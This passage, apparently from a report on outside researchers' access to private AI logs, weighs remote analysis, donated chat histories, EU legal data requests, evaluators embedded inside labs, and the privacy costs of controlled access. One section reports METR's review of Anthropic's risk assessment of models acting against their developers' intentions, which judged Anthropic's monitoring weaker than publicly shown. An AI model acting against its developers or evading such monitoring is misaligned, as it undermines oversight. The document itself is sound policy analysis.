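*Remote analysis* lets researchers study records without seeing them. The developer publishes synthetic or dummy records in the same format as the real log. Researchers use these to write and debug their code, then send the code to the developer or an independent host, which runs it on the real log and returns the results. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English health records, works this way, and its staff check results before releasing them.

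The synthetic records need the right fields, plausible values and enough variety to expose bugs, but they don't have to be accurate, since nobody draws conclusions from them. A generator that destroys the order of events would work, and so would records invented from the field names alone, which use no privacy budget. The final analysis still uses the real order, so researchers could test whether an instruction at step 1 affects an agent's behaviour at step 200.

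The results can still leak private information. A careless or malicious program could print a whole conversation, or report an average for a group of one. The host can check each result by hand, or add noise to give it a differential privacy guarantee. If the host adds noise, each study uses up some of the privacy budget.

Remote analysis also works badly for exploring a log. Unlike Dubois and colleagues, a researcher who sends a classifier to count refusals can't read the transcripts to find the ones it missed. A host could let a few approved people read a random sample and correct the classifier, but those people would have direct access to private conversations.

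The researcher must also trust the host to run the right code on the right data. An independent host would help, provided the developer doesn't choose which records to send. Otherwise researchers could end up in the same dispute over missing conversations as the news organisations.

### Donated conversations for approved academics

Researchers can ask users for their logs directly instead of depending on the developer. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who were paid to export their ChatGPT histories. Software on each participant's device removed names, e-mail addresses and other direct identifiers before the upload.

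Roy Chowdhury and Garimella decided against publishing the text of the conversations. The chat histories can cover several years, and the life events in them could identify someone even without a name. The participants had also agreed to research use but not to publication. The public release gives each conversation's topic, purpose, language and month, along with the participant's age, gender and country. Researchers at academic institutions can apply to see a defined part of the text for a stated purpose. They must sign an agreement not to identify anyone, pass the data on or use it commercially.

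The public labels are enough to repeat every calculation in the study, but not to check whether the labels are right. One classifier marked conversations in which users were expressing themselves rather than asking for information or delegating a task. One of the researchers labelled a sample by hand and found that only 35% of the conversations the classifier had marked fit that description. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reported this result and treat the classifier's figures as an upper bound.

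The labels aren't completely safe either, because they contain no noise. Only 33 of the Pakistani participants were over 35, so anyone who knew that an acquaintance in Pakistan over that age had taken part could narrow the search to those 33.

The policy also excludes journalists, companies and researchers without an academic post. Roy Chowdhury is listed as an independent researcher, so an outsider in the same position might not qualify. The participants are unrepresentative because they all did paid online work and were willing to share their histories. Donations can't supply evaluation or training logs, which only the developer has.

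### A legal right to ask

The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large online platforms and search engines. A national regulator vets each application, so the company doesn't choose who gets access. The right covers an AI chatbot only if the European Commission has designated the chatbot, or a search service within it, under one of those two categories.

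Even then, the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections, public health or children. This could cover many studies of usage logs. Evaluation and training logs would be harder to obtain, because they mostly record work done inside the company before people use the product. The company can also ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data.

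### Evaluators inside the labs

Some AI developers now let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees' access. It compared them to examiners based inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

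In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could make a warning about a model much less useful if the model is already in wide use when the public hears the warning.

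METR's October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's risk report shows how much private evidence can matter. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

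Someone who relied on the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. A private synthetic release might not have corrected this, because it could have hidden or altered the examples.

However, the public can't examine those examples. If Anthropic and METR disagreed about what the examples showed, outsiders would have to decide whom to trust. Redactions, like those OpenAI made to METR's report on the July incident, make that decision harder.

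### The price of a closed door

A differential privacy guarantee is equally strong whether ten people or ten million read the release, even if all of them are hostile, whereas controlled access gets riskier with each person admitted. If everyone who sees a log has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, perhaps through carelessness or a stolen laptop, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with six people and 63% with 100. A single leak could expose the entire log. Contracts can deter misuse, but they can't prevent someone from privately running an attack that costs less than a dollar per person.

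This is a good reason to admit few people, but a small group will ask fewer questions and miss more. Physical controls also exclude people in practice. In the copyright case, OpenAI proposed that the plaintiffs inspect its training data on laptops it provided, in a single room in San Francisco. Two of the plaintiffs' law firms had no office in the city. Many universities couldn't afford to work that way.

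The developer also usually decides whom to admit, which logs to keep and what counts as confidential. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. Published terms that deny the developer a veto reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the developer may still be able to end the arrangement.

Replication is also harder. A second team has to gain admission, and it can only check the first team's work if the log still exists in the same form. A developer could help by keeping a fixed copy of the data and publishing the code and a record of every redaction. Logs without personal data or secrets don't need controlled access. Kirgis and colleagues note that the leaderboards for SWE-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to release agents' logs along with their scores, so anyone who doubts a result can read what the agent did.
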